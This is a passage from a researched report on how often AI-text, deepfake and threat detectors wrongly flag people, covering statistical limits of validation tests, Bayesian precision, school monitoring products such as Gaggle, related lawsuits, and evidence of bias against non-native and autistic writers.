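Extra text in the files also affected the results. The researchers removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting codes before scoring, which changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to not AI. An office that uploads whole application forms may therefore flag applicants because of the form's standard text.

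### What zero errors in 200 texts can show

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts before using them to measure how often AI search engines cite AI-written pages. The texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles from RAID, a public test collection. Neither detector flagged any of them. This result is consistent with the false positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 that the vendors report, but also with a much higher rate.

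Suppose the true false positive rate is p. The chance that a detector gets one human text right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n texts right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the test leaves reasonably open is the one at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

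p ≈ 3 / n

If a detector wrongly flags none of 200 human-written texts, the statisticians' rule of three puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 3/200, or 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A detector with a 1.5% rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing this test without an error. If a university used it to scan 10,000 honest essays, it would wrongly flag about 150 of them, compared with one at the vendors' rate.

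To support a claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 human texts with no errors. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 Chicago passages, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas also tried a policy cap of 0.01%, which is only a fifth of a passage in a sample of 1,992, so a detector could meet the cap only by flagging nothing.

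If a test finds errors, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. An office that finds three wrong flags among 2,000 old essays has measured a rate of 0.15% but should plan for one as high as 0.39%.

The rule assumes that the test texts are a random sample of the kind of speech the detector will be used on. An immigration officer can learn very little about a detector's error rate on asylum statements from a test on two hundred Wikipedia pages and news articles, even if the detector wrongly flagged none of them. The false positive rate is also not the same as the share of flags that are wrong.

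### Where the best text detectors still go wrong

Pangram and GPTZero passed a test on texts of known origin but did less well on articles from the open web. Allaham and Diakopoulos took 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. The two detectors labelled 19 of them differently. If all 105 were AI-written, which the researchers thought reasonable but could not confirm, each detector missed about 30%. Pangram's average confidence was the maximum possible for the articles it labelled as human, so high confidence from one detector doesn't rule out the opposite result from another.

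Results can differ far more among weaker tools. On the human-written manuscripts that Park and colleagues used, false positive rates ranged from under 1% for some detectors to nearly 100% for others.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, examined 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, though by the rule of three their false positive rates could still be as high as about 1%. GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose language model prompted to detect AI writing, flagged 46.7% of the same abstracts. An official who pastes a document into a chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it may face a similar error rate.

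Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong, because researchers may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology ones. Perhaps theologians use AI more than chemists do, but scores also rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, which are common in theology. Old texts give a clean measure of errors on writing done without AI, but their main weakness as a test is that people now write with AI tools at hand, often with permission to use them.

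Karr and colleagues therefore asked a language model to improve the prose of each original abstract. The ideas were still the human authors' own. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished old abstracts and 80% of the polished recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so these figures probably overstate how often the detectors flag text that a model has only corrected for grammar. Changing the threshold hardly helped, since Pangram's rate on the polished recent abstracts stayed between 80% and 85% at every setting from 0.4 to 0.6.

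If a detector flags a human-written text that was edited with AI, the flag is correct under a total ban on AI, but under a rule like NIH's the writer may have done nothing wrong. An agency whose rules permit AI editing should include such texts in its validation test and count flags on them as false positives.

Human text can also change in ways a reader would not notice. Shill and Nandi found that, after such changes, some detectors flagged up to 100% of human texts at thresholds that had flagged 1% of the clean versions. Cleaning the file before scoring reversed much of this, which is another reason to validate the whole procedure, including how staff copy and upload documents. Their tests covered academic and open-source tools, so commercial products may do better. Some detectors also did worse on short texts. RADAR, one of the nine tested, flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at a threshold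 meant to flag 1%. Fast-DetectGPT kept its false positives at 1% on texts that short, but it caught only 32% of the machine-written ones, down from 72%.

Detectors often miss machine text that somebody has rewritten to disguise it. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero caught very little of it. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had tested a different rewriting tool and found Pangram fairly resistant to it, while GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten text in most genres, so results depend on which tool and which version a tester uses. A low score therefore doesn't clear anyone, and enforcement by detector will tend to catch honest and careless people more often than those who set out to deceive.

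### Images, audio and video

Deepfake detectors performed poorly until recently. In its review of earlier work, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. The newest tests show big improvements by some products and very large differences between products.

The most thorough comparison is for audio detectors, which Podonos ranks on an independent leaderboard. According to its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Podonos keeps the correct answers secret because vendors routinely report about 99% accuracy on their own test sets, and such figures are easy to inflate and can't be compared. The test has 4,524 English clips averaging under five seconds, half of them real speech and half from about 25 voice generators. Each detector runs at its maker's default threshold. Selvarajan, Verma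 and Singh (2026) describe the October 2026 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for the company that came first, so their emphasis calls for some caution, but the scores are from Podonos.

Neural Defend's two models made three errors each. Across all the commercial products, the false positive rate ran from 0.1% to 53.7%. Reality Defender declined to score 17.2% of the files and had the highest false positive rate. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reported the same rate from the first round of the test, in May, so that figure may describe an older version of the product. Hive flagged 2.4% of the real speech but missed 30.5% of the fakes. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download did about as well as guessing, and one flagged every clip. Between May and October,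 the leader's error rate fell from 1.95% to 0.07%, and the number of systems with at least 95% accuracy rose from two to 13.

Podonos' setup favours the vendors in some respects. Most of them ran their own software on the clips and sent in the answers, and under the current rules a vendor sees its score before deciding whether to publish it. The real speech comes from public collections, which vendors may have trained on. Phone calls are harder to judge. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate telephone networks but has not yet published results for them, so police testing a threat left on voicemail have no figure from this leaderboard that fits their case.

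In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran 36 detectors on 100 still images picked to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 real. Three of the five commercial services, TruthScan, Hive and Sightengine, flagged none of the real photographs but caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes. Neural Defend caught nearly all the fakes and flagged three of the real photographs. Reality Defender caught 84% of the fakes and flagged two real ones. Its audio product did far worse, so a test of one product is weak evidence of how another from the same company will perform.

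Twenty-one real images are too few to measure a false positive rate precisely. A perfect score on them is compatible with a true rate of about 13%, and Neural Defend's three errors are compatible with anything up to about a third. The collection is better for learning how detectors fail than how often they do. It also shows why accuracy alone can mislead. One free detector caught every fake and had an accuracy of 81%, but it also flagged 19 of the 21 real photographs, and a program that called everything fake would have scored 79%.

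Some of these failures come from the choice of threshold. TruthScan gave a fake image a higher score than a real one about 92% of the time, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 35% of the fakes. An agency with a few thousand genuine photographs of the right kind could use the policy cap method to find a better threshold.

For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The New York Times tested detectors on material closer to what circulates online. The detectors did better on real images than on fake ones, and they performed well on real videos such as iPhone recordings and news clips. AI-generated audio fooled some of them, but all correctly accepted as real speech a clip of a reporter reading an AI-written text aloud. Most failed to detect AI alterations to parts of real photographs, including an image the White House had posted of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

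Light editing can also make a detector flag authentic footage as AI-generated. The media monitoring company NewsGuard describes an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café, which Hive rated 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Someone had apparently applied a filter that slightly blurred the background. Social media users then cited the score as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Comparing the video with other pictures from the same café confirmed that it was genuine, and anyone could have done this without a detector.

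Tools that look for a hidden watermark fail differently. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports on a Reuters test in which Meta's tool failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. People often crop pictures before sharing them, so failing to find a watermark doesn't show that a picture is real.

### Vendor claims and the Workado order

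Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, brought a complaint against the company. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* adds that Workado had not built or trained the model but had taken it from Hugging Face, a public repository. The model's developers had trained it only on academic writing and ChatGPT output. Workado told customers that the detector had been trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

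The complaint, as CyberScoop quotes it, gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written non-academic text that the product detected. An FTC official compared the product to a coin toss, which would be fair if 53% were its overall accuracy on an even mix of human and AI texts, but not if it is only a detection rate. A detector that catches half of all AI texts would be quite useful if it never flagged a human one, and worthless if it also flagged half of all human texts. The published figure doesn't show which is the case. A person facing an accusation needs the false positive rate, which is the share of human texts wrongly flagged.

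The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz dates the FTC's final order against Workado to 28 August 2025. Workado settled without formally admitting wrongdoing. According to the FTC's summary, the company may make claims about how well a detector works only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more.

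The order covers only one company's advertising, so it does not stop a school or an agency from acting on the detector's results. But it gives public buyers a reasonable standard for contracts with any vendor. They can require the test data behind each claim, the version and threshold tested, the false positive rate on human texts of the relevant kind and length, and a new test whenever the vendor changes the model. If a vendor refused, that would be a good reason not to use its product in any decision that harms a speaker.

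## Calculating how often a flag is right

An official who receives a flag needs to know precision, the share of flags that are right. The false positive rate isn't enough, because it describes only innocent items, and the official does not yet know whether this item is innocent. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so the same program can be reliable in one office and nearly useless in another.

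### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose an agency scans 100,000 posts for threats. Its detector flags 90% of real threats and 1% of harmless posts. If 1% of the posts are threats, there are 1,000 threats and 99,000 harmless posts. The detector flags 900 of the threats and 990 of the harmless posts, so its precision is 900/1,890, or 48%. More than half of the flags are on posts by people who threatened nobody, because there are 99 harmless posts for every threat.

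| Base rate | Real threats | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |

The number of wrong flags changes little from row to row. Precision rises because there are more real threats to find. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the formula is

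precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A 1% false positive rate means that a detector flags 1% of innocent posts. The chance that a flagged post is innocent also depends on the base rate, and is 52% at a base rate of 1% and 92% at a base rate of 0.1%. People often confuse the two and think a flagged person has only a 1% chance of being innocent, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

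### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 90%/1% = 90. It means that a threat is 90 times as likely to get a flag as a harmless post is. Then, by a form of Bayes' theorem,

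odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 1%, the odds after the flag are 1/99 × 90, or 0.91. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives 0.91/1.91, or 48%, as before.

This form separates what the detector contributes from what the official already knew. A vendor can measure the likelihood ratio, but it can't know the odds before the flag, which depend on whose speech the agency scans and why.

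It also lets an official work backwards from the certainty a measure requires. A 95% chance of being right means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds before the flag must be at least 19/90, a base rate of about 17%. To be 99% sure, the official would need a base rate of about 52%, which means thinking the post was more likely than not a threat before the detector scored it. The usual standard in American civil cases is "more likely than not", which needs a base rate of only about 1.1%.

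When the target is rare, lowering the false positive rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that caught every threat would raise precision from 48% to only 50%. If the agency instead cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, precision would reach 90%. A stricter threshold that achieved the same 0.1% rate but caught only half of the threats would still give 83%.

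Agencies seldom know their base rate, but they always know how many items they flagged, and that is enough to set a limit on the errors. Wrong flags come only from innocent items, so they can't exceed the false positive rate times everything scanned. The share of flags that are wrong is therefore at most

false positive rate / share of items flagged

In the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero's strictest rule flagged 29.4% of the 2025 essays, and its error rate on essays from before ChatGPT was at most 0.3%. Dividing the error rate by the share flagged gives a limit of about 1% on the proportion of those flags that were wrong, if the error rate had not changed since. For an agency that flags 1,089 of 100,000 posts with a 1% false positive rate, the same calculation shows only that at most 92% of its flags are wrong.

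If the agency also knows the detection rate, it can estimate the base rate:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For 1,890 flags this gives (1.89 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 1%. When the target is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. With 1,089 flags the estimate is 0.1%, but it would double if the false positive rate were actually 0.9% instead of 1%.

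### Screening everyone and testing a suspect

Suppose a councillor tells the police that a former employee has been waiting outside her house. About one in five such complaints involves a real threat. An officer runs the man's latest message through the detector, which flags it. The odds of a real threat were 1 to 4 before the flag and are 22.5 to 1 after it, a probability of 96%. If the officer had instead found the same message, with the same score, by scanning every post in the city, where one in a thousand is a threat, the probability would be 8%, because the officer would have had no earlier reason to suspect this man.

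That reason must be separate from the words the detector scored. If the councillor complained only about the message, the officer's starting odds already reflect its wording, and the flag adds little new evidence. The reason should also concern the individual. An officer who starts from higher odds for everyone of a certain nationality is relying on a guess about a group. The likelihood ratio may also be wrong for that group, since error rates can differ between groups.

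A flag from mass screening can still be a reason to look further, and EU authorities face similarly low odds when they run airline passengers' data through automated checks. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds that a flagged threat is real are 0.09 to 1. To be 95% sure that it is real, the official needs further evidence that is about 210 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is harmless. A loaded gun and a map to the councillor's house might be strong enough, but a single odd search on the sender's phone would fall far short.

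### When two detectors agree

An instructor or officer who doubts a flag may try a second detector. If the two detectors' errors were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply, so two detectors like the one above would have a joint ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100. At a base rate of 0.1%, a second flag would raise the probability that the text is AI-generated from 8% to 89%.

Errors are rarely independent, because detectors of the same kind tend to respond to the same features. Two text detectors may both give high scores to plain, predictable prose, and two threat classifiers may both give high scores to the word "kill". Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the threats that the first one caught, but also half of the harmless posts that the first one wrongly flagged. Both detectors would then flag about 86 of the 90 threats and about 500 of the 999 harmless posts, and precision would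 rise only from 8% to about 15%. If the second detector repeated all of the first one's mistakes, its agreement would not raise precision at all.

An agency can measure how often a second detector repeats the first one's false flags. After testing the first detector on speech it knows to be innocent, the agency can run the second on just the items the first wrongly flagged. If the second also flags most of them, officials should not count its agreement as corroboration.

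### Many posts by one person

Precision falls further when the agency counts flagged people rather than flagged texts because, as with the scholarship essays, an author's risk of a wrong flag grows with every text checked. If each harmless text has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, someone who writes fifty of them has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag.

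Suppose the 100,000 posts come from 2,000 people who wrote 50 each, and 20 of those people are dangerous. Even if the detector catches all 20, it will also flag about 780 of the 1,980 harmless people at least once. Only about one in 40 of the people flagged is dangerous.

Several flags on one account don't prove much either. By chance alone, about 9% of harmless authors would get two or more wrong flags, and 1.4% would get three or more. On a list of 2,000 people, that 1.4% is about 28 accounts that seem to show a pattern. Someone who writes horror fiction or jokes about murder every day may get many more wrong flags, so each extra flag is even weaker evidence.

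### What school monitoring has produced

American schools screen speech on a large scale. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell such monitoring. Ten reported using AI to flag students' activity, 12 reported monitoring around the clock, and only six reported having a human team to review the flags.

Gaggle is one of the largest. According to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026), it serves more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts and scans the emails, documents, chats and images in their school accounts, even when they log in from their own devices. Software picks out suspicious items and moderators review them. Minor matters such as swearing are filed as "violations". "Questionable content" goes to the school as a non-urgent alert, and "possible student situations", which involve imminent danger, prompt an immediate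 call.

Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives national totals for the 2024–25 school year. The company scanned nearly 6.9 billion items. Its staff reviewed more than 8.7 million of them and passed 482,203 incidents to schools, 26,855 of them as emergency calls. If the software chose the items for review, about 17 of every 18 flags were wrong by the company's own standard for an incident, even though the software wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of everything it scanned, a much lower false positive rate than in the worked example. Precision may be somewhat higher than one in 18, because one incident can involve several items.

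The alerts that reach a school have already passed this review, and many are still wrong. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents to the school district over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to the Associated Press analysis *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Homework caused more than 200 false alarms. Staff called students from a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity. The system had already deleted the pictures from their accounts, and the students cleared themselves only because some had kept copies.

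The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that Gaggle made 408 detections in the first weeks after its launch in late 2023. Of these, 188 led to alerts, nine of them urgent. Some of the non-urgent alerts concerned students describing their struggles in college application essays. One notification led to a brief lockdown at a high school before officials concluded that nobody had made a threat.

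Officers in Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, told the school board that their safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that these had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under the Baker Act, a state law on forced mental health evaluation. That is about one case for every seven alerts. This ratio doesn't measure how often the alerts were right, because a student who wasn't hospitalised may have needed help and one who was may have been in no danger. The figures are also hard to compare with those from Lawrence, a much smaller district that received more than twice as many alerts in ten months as Polk's programme did in four years. Polk's total may include only the more serious alerts.

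### Arrests and suspensions

The arrest in Tennessee mentioned earlier began with a group chat at Fairview Middle School in August 2023. Friends had teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". She was using her school account, which Gaggle monitored, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother told the Associated Press that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

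Her parents sued the Williamson County school board. According to ProPublica and the Nashville station WPLN News, the board argued that state law required it to suspend her and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. Judge Aleta Trauger replied that this reading "leads to absurdity", and in November 2024 she let the due process claim over the suspension go ahead. The suit was still pending in January 2025.

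She also wrote that the implausibility of a middle school student killing all Mexicans "ought to affect the threat analysis". In the terms used above, she was asking the school to consider the odds before the flag. The board's reading of the law did not allow that, because sending every threatening phrase to the police means treating precision as 100%. Such a rule can operate without any software. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, police arrested an 11-year-old who, according to the suit his family filed, had answered "Yeah" when another student asked if he was going to shoot up the school.

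In Marana, Arizona, a student typed an email telling a teacher to give him a better grade or he would "shoot up da skool". His parents say that he meant it as a joke, deleted it and never sent it. Gaggle flagged the draft, the principal called his mother within an hour, and the district suspended him for ten days. The law firm AALRR, which represents school districts, describes the family's lawsuit alongside the one in Lawrence. Gaggle's flag was accurate about the words the student typed, but it is weak evidence on whether an unsent draft was a threat, which the family disputes.

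Lightspeed Alert, a competing product, also picks up deleted text. At an arts school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. A student journalist there said staff took them away about five minutes later.

### The defence of monitoring

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the Tennessee school had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police. Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, said its software helps understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". In Lawrence, Anthony Lewis, the superintendent at the time of the launch, said staff believed some alerts had saved students' lives. The district also says Gaggle makes far fewer mistakes than the district's older keyword filter, which produced 546,572 detections in the same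 weeks that Gaggle produced 408.

The better defence is that low precision can be acceptable when the response is mild. Responding does more good than harm, on average, when

odds that the flag is right > harm of a needless response / harm of ignoring a real danger

If ignoring a suicidal student is 100 times as bad as an awkward talk with a counsellor, the school should arrange the talk whenever the odds that the student is suicidal are better than 1 to 100. Alerts that are right a third of the time easily pass that test. When the flag is wrong, an arrest, a suspension or a forced hospital stay does far more harm than an unneeded talk. Schools rarely have to choose between arresting a child and ignoring the message, since someone can read the rest of the conversation and call a parent. In the Tennessee case, that would probably have settled the matter in ten minutes.

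The evidence that monitoring saves lives is much weaker than vendors suggest. Gaggle reports that it helped save 1,088 students in 2024–25, which would be about 19 per 100,000 of its 5.8 million students. Suicide kills roughly 10 in 100,000 American teenagers aged 15 to 19 each year, and far fewer younger children. Cai points out that Gaggle's figures are self-reported and that nobody can verify them.

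Gaggle has also cited a survey in which school staff credited their monitoring platforms with helping to prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. That would be 250 per 100,000 students a year, about 25 times the actual death rate among older teenagers. Staff who help in a rescue naturally feel that they saved a life, but those surveyed must mostly have counted students who would have survived anyway.

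The survey appeared in Gaggle's reply to a public records request. In *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, Budington asked the Lawrence district in 2024 for any audit of the software's effectiveness or bias. The district had none. Its only relevant record was a summary of the number of alerts in each category. Gaggle declined to answer fully, citing intellectual property.

A tally of alerts can't show how many students in danger the software missed. Emergencies are too rare for a school to find the missed ones by reading a random sample of unflagged items. Gaggle made one emergency call for roughly every 257,000 items it scanned, so if missed emergencies were equally common, a sample of 10,000 items would most likely contain none. A district would learn more by checking whether an alert came before each known crisis, such as a suicide attempt or a student bringing a weapon to school.

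The label "non-issue" is the opinion of a school official who has looked into the alert. Some of Lawrence's non-issues could have been real, because a frightened student may well have told the official that everything was fine. An official who expects alerts to be serious may also treat a harmless one as a real issue.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students, most of them student journalists, sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They argue that the monitoring violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. According to the complaint, Gaggle removed article drafts and emails and flagged an art student's photography as child pornography. The district had agreed to exempt student journalists, but the plaintiffs say it never did. The district defends the monitoring as a way to keep students safe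 and comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law that requires schools receiving certain funds to monitor what minors do online.

The district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a board vote. Its lawyers then argued that the switch should end the case. Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed in April 2026, finding that the district had not "ceased or altered" the conduct at issue apart from changing vendors, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. The constitutional claims against the district continue. Vratil dismissed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She also dismissed graduates' requests for an order against future monitoring, because the district no longer monitors them.

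The students also had to fight for records about the switch, which the district first said would cost almost $13,000 to process. Vratil ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith. In July she ordered it to pay the students $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*, 2026). The main case was still going in late September (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026). The court has scheduled a jury trial for 4 January 2027 and expects it to last eight to ten days.

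## Checking who is wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others dates from the first months of ChatGPT. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

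All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If the detectors' errors were independent, we would expect this for about three essays at most, since 0.61⁷ is roughly 3%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the common cause is plain wording. People who write in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so a language model can predict their next word more easily. The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's word choices, the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%.

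The study has several weaknesses. The American pupils were probably younger than the TOEFL writers and wrote for a different test, and either difference could change a detector's score. The rewriting experiment avoids this problem by comparing each essay with its own rewritten version, but the simplified American essays contained ChatGPT's wording, so flagging them was not clearly a mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The lead author's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (Liang, 2026), repeats the results, but they describe the detectors of early 2023.

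### Newer detectors and non-native writers

Turnitin responded with its own test, which found no significant gap between native and non-native writers in submissions that met its 300-word minimum. It concluded that detectors need longer samples to keep false positives down. According to GradPilot, a commercial website that compares detectors, Pangram reported in April 2025 that it had flagged none of the original TOEFL essays and about 0.03% of texts across four collections of writing by English learners. By the rule of three, flagging none of 91 essays is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.3%. Pangram could also have trained on the essays, which Liang's team had published. Because both companies sell detectors, a buyer should ask for the data behind their figures.

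Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the GRE test for graduate admissions, also found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers in the detectors they built for GRE essays. The detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy. Unlike most agencies, ETS could train its detectors on essays from the population it meant to screen. A detector trained on thousands of essays that non-native speakers wrote themselves has a good chance of learning to classify such essays as human.

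*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) independently tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on abstracts of scholarly articles, some of which ChatGPT or Gemini had polished. It did find that the tools' errors fell disproportionately on non-native speakers and on certain disciplines. The large audits of commercial detectors described earlier don't settle this question, because they break down errors by genre and length rather than by the writer's first language.

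### What editing does to the score

Comparing groups of writers always leaves some doubt, because the groups differ in topic, age and training as well as language. Park and colleagues avoided this by comparing 135,389 texts by non-native speakers, from 2018 to 2025, with the same texts after native speakers had edited them. The editors worked for Wordvice, which sells this editing service, and one of the three authors also works there. This connection matters because Wordvice's customers would benefit from evidence that detectors misjudge edited prose.

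The 13 detectors, whose false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, also reacted to the same edits in opposite directions on texts from before ChatGPT:

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |

A researcher who paid for an editor would have halved their risk of being wrongly flagged by MAGE but raised their risk with LastDE+ by more than a third. Heavier editing changed the scores more. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most edited fifth.

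The exact sizes of these changes are less certain because the paper reports them twice, with different figures. For the period before ChatGPT, it gives MAGE's drop as 9.1 points in one place and 13.0 in another. For a detector called DiVeye, the two figures differ in direction. Park and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and tested no commercial product. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show that non-native writers fare worse. It does show that some detectors react strongly to the quality of the English even when the author and the content stay the same.

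Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that native speakers who write careful, formal prose are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Smirnov's explanation is that many trained detectors mostly pick up how typical a text is, and polished formal writing is very typical. One public detector flagged 56% of formal student essays at a threshold meant to produce 1% false alarms. Non-native and dialect texts did much better in these tests. But correcting the grammar of non-native essays raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the rise for writing that was already fluent. On this account, learners become more likely to be wrongly flagged as their English improves.

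AI editing is a newer source of wrong flags. In 2023, ChatGPT's help made a non-native writer's essay look more human to detectors, but now it makes writing look more AI-generated. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a test of letters to journals in which 97% to 100% of the originals were classified as human, while 75% to 85% were classified as AI-generated after ChatGPT had polished them. Karr and colleagues found much the same with published abstracts, and point out that this adds to the risk for English learners who use AI to translate. Where the rules allow such help, the people wrongly flagged would mostly be those who need it.

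### School pupils and autistic writers

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison of groups than Liang's in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of them English learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag learners' essays, but the gap was usually small. Three detectors scored learners' essays at least 0.13 higher on average than other pupils' essays, and for the other 13 the average scores differed by less than 0.05 in either direction.

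The gaps for learners were largest in detectors that an agency should reject anyway because they are inaccurate. Four detectors had a gap that was both statistically significant and sizeable, and they ranked a machine-written essay as more likely to be machine-written than a human one only 26% to 81% of the time. Stowe and colleagues found no meaningful gap for learners in the three most accurate detectors, which ranked the essays correctly at least 91% of the time.

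The paper's main analysis may understate the problem. It is a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others fixed, including, in this case, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is. If learners get flagged because their wording is predictable, holding perplexity fixed removes part of the gap. The raw differences in scores don't have this flaw.

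Seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other pupils, while only one flagged White English learners significantly more often. Sample size probably explains some of this difference, because the data included 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a gap of the same size is easier to confirm in a larger group. Most detectors were also more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils and less likely to flag essays by Black pupils.

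The evidence is thinner for autistic writers. Some have reported that their style gets them accused of using AI. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from 13 autism forums and 1.5% of those from 12 popular general forums. With every post cut to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

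The difference is statistically significant but small, and it comes from one outdated detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, so both groups include autistic and non-autistic writers. Some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release and may be AI-written. The cause of the gap is also unclear, because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity, which should have produced fewer flags. The study doesn't show whether modern detectors wrongly flag autistic writers more often, but it gives public bodies that use them a reason to check.

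Unequal accusations can also come from people's decisions. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. If most detectors are less likely to flag Black pupils' essays, the difference may come from whose work teachers decide to check and whose denials they believe.

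### Dialects and less-resourced languages

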